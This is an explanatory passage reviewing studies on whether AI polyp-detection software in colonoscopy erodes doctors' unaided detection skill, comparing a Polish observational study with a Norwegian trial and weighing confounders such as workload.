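A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence of this skill loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence. Budzyń's group examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced the software. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and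 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The difference was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors.

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season or already been falling. The date of the examination decided whether doctors used the software, so they were probably not just saving it for difficult patients. But the centres also became much busier, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. In the later period, the centres performed 734 colonoscopies with the software as well as the 648 without it, raising the total by about three quarters.

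Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. If the software helps and nothing else had changed, this drop suggests that the doctors had lost a good deal of skill. But a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain it just as well.

A later Norwegian trial did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

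| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After it was removed, their detection rate was not significantly different from their original rate, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed at any stage. They had gained nothing measurable from the software, so perhaps they had not come to rely on it.

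The Norwegian trial is not a true replication of the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may become less attentive while they alternate between working with and without the software, then recover once they stop using it. The Norwegian trial also counted only larger polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones. Its results for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so they can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

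The software could plausibly reduce doctors' attention. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they used such software. They also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that unaided detection did not decline over three years after the software's introduction. But doctors may have improved with practice over that long a period, for reasons unrelated to the software.

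Learning with the software might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with it did better in their later independent work than those who had trained without it. They studied only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily account for the result. A larger trial could randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then measure how many adenomas each group finds without it.
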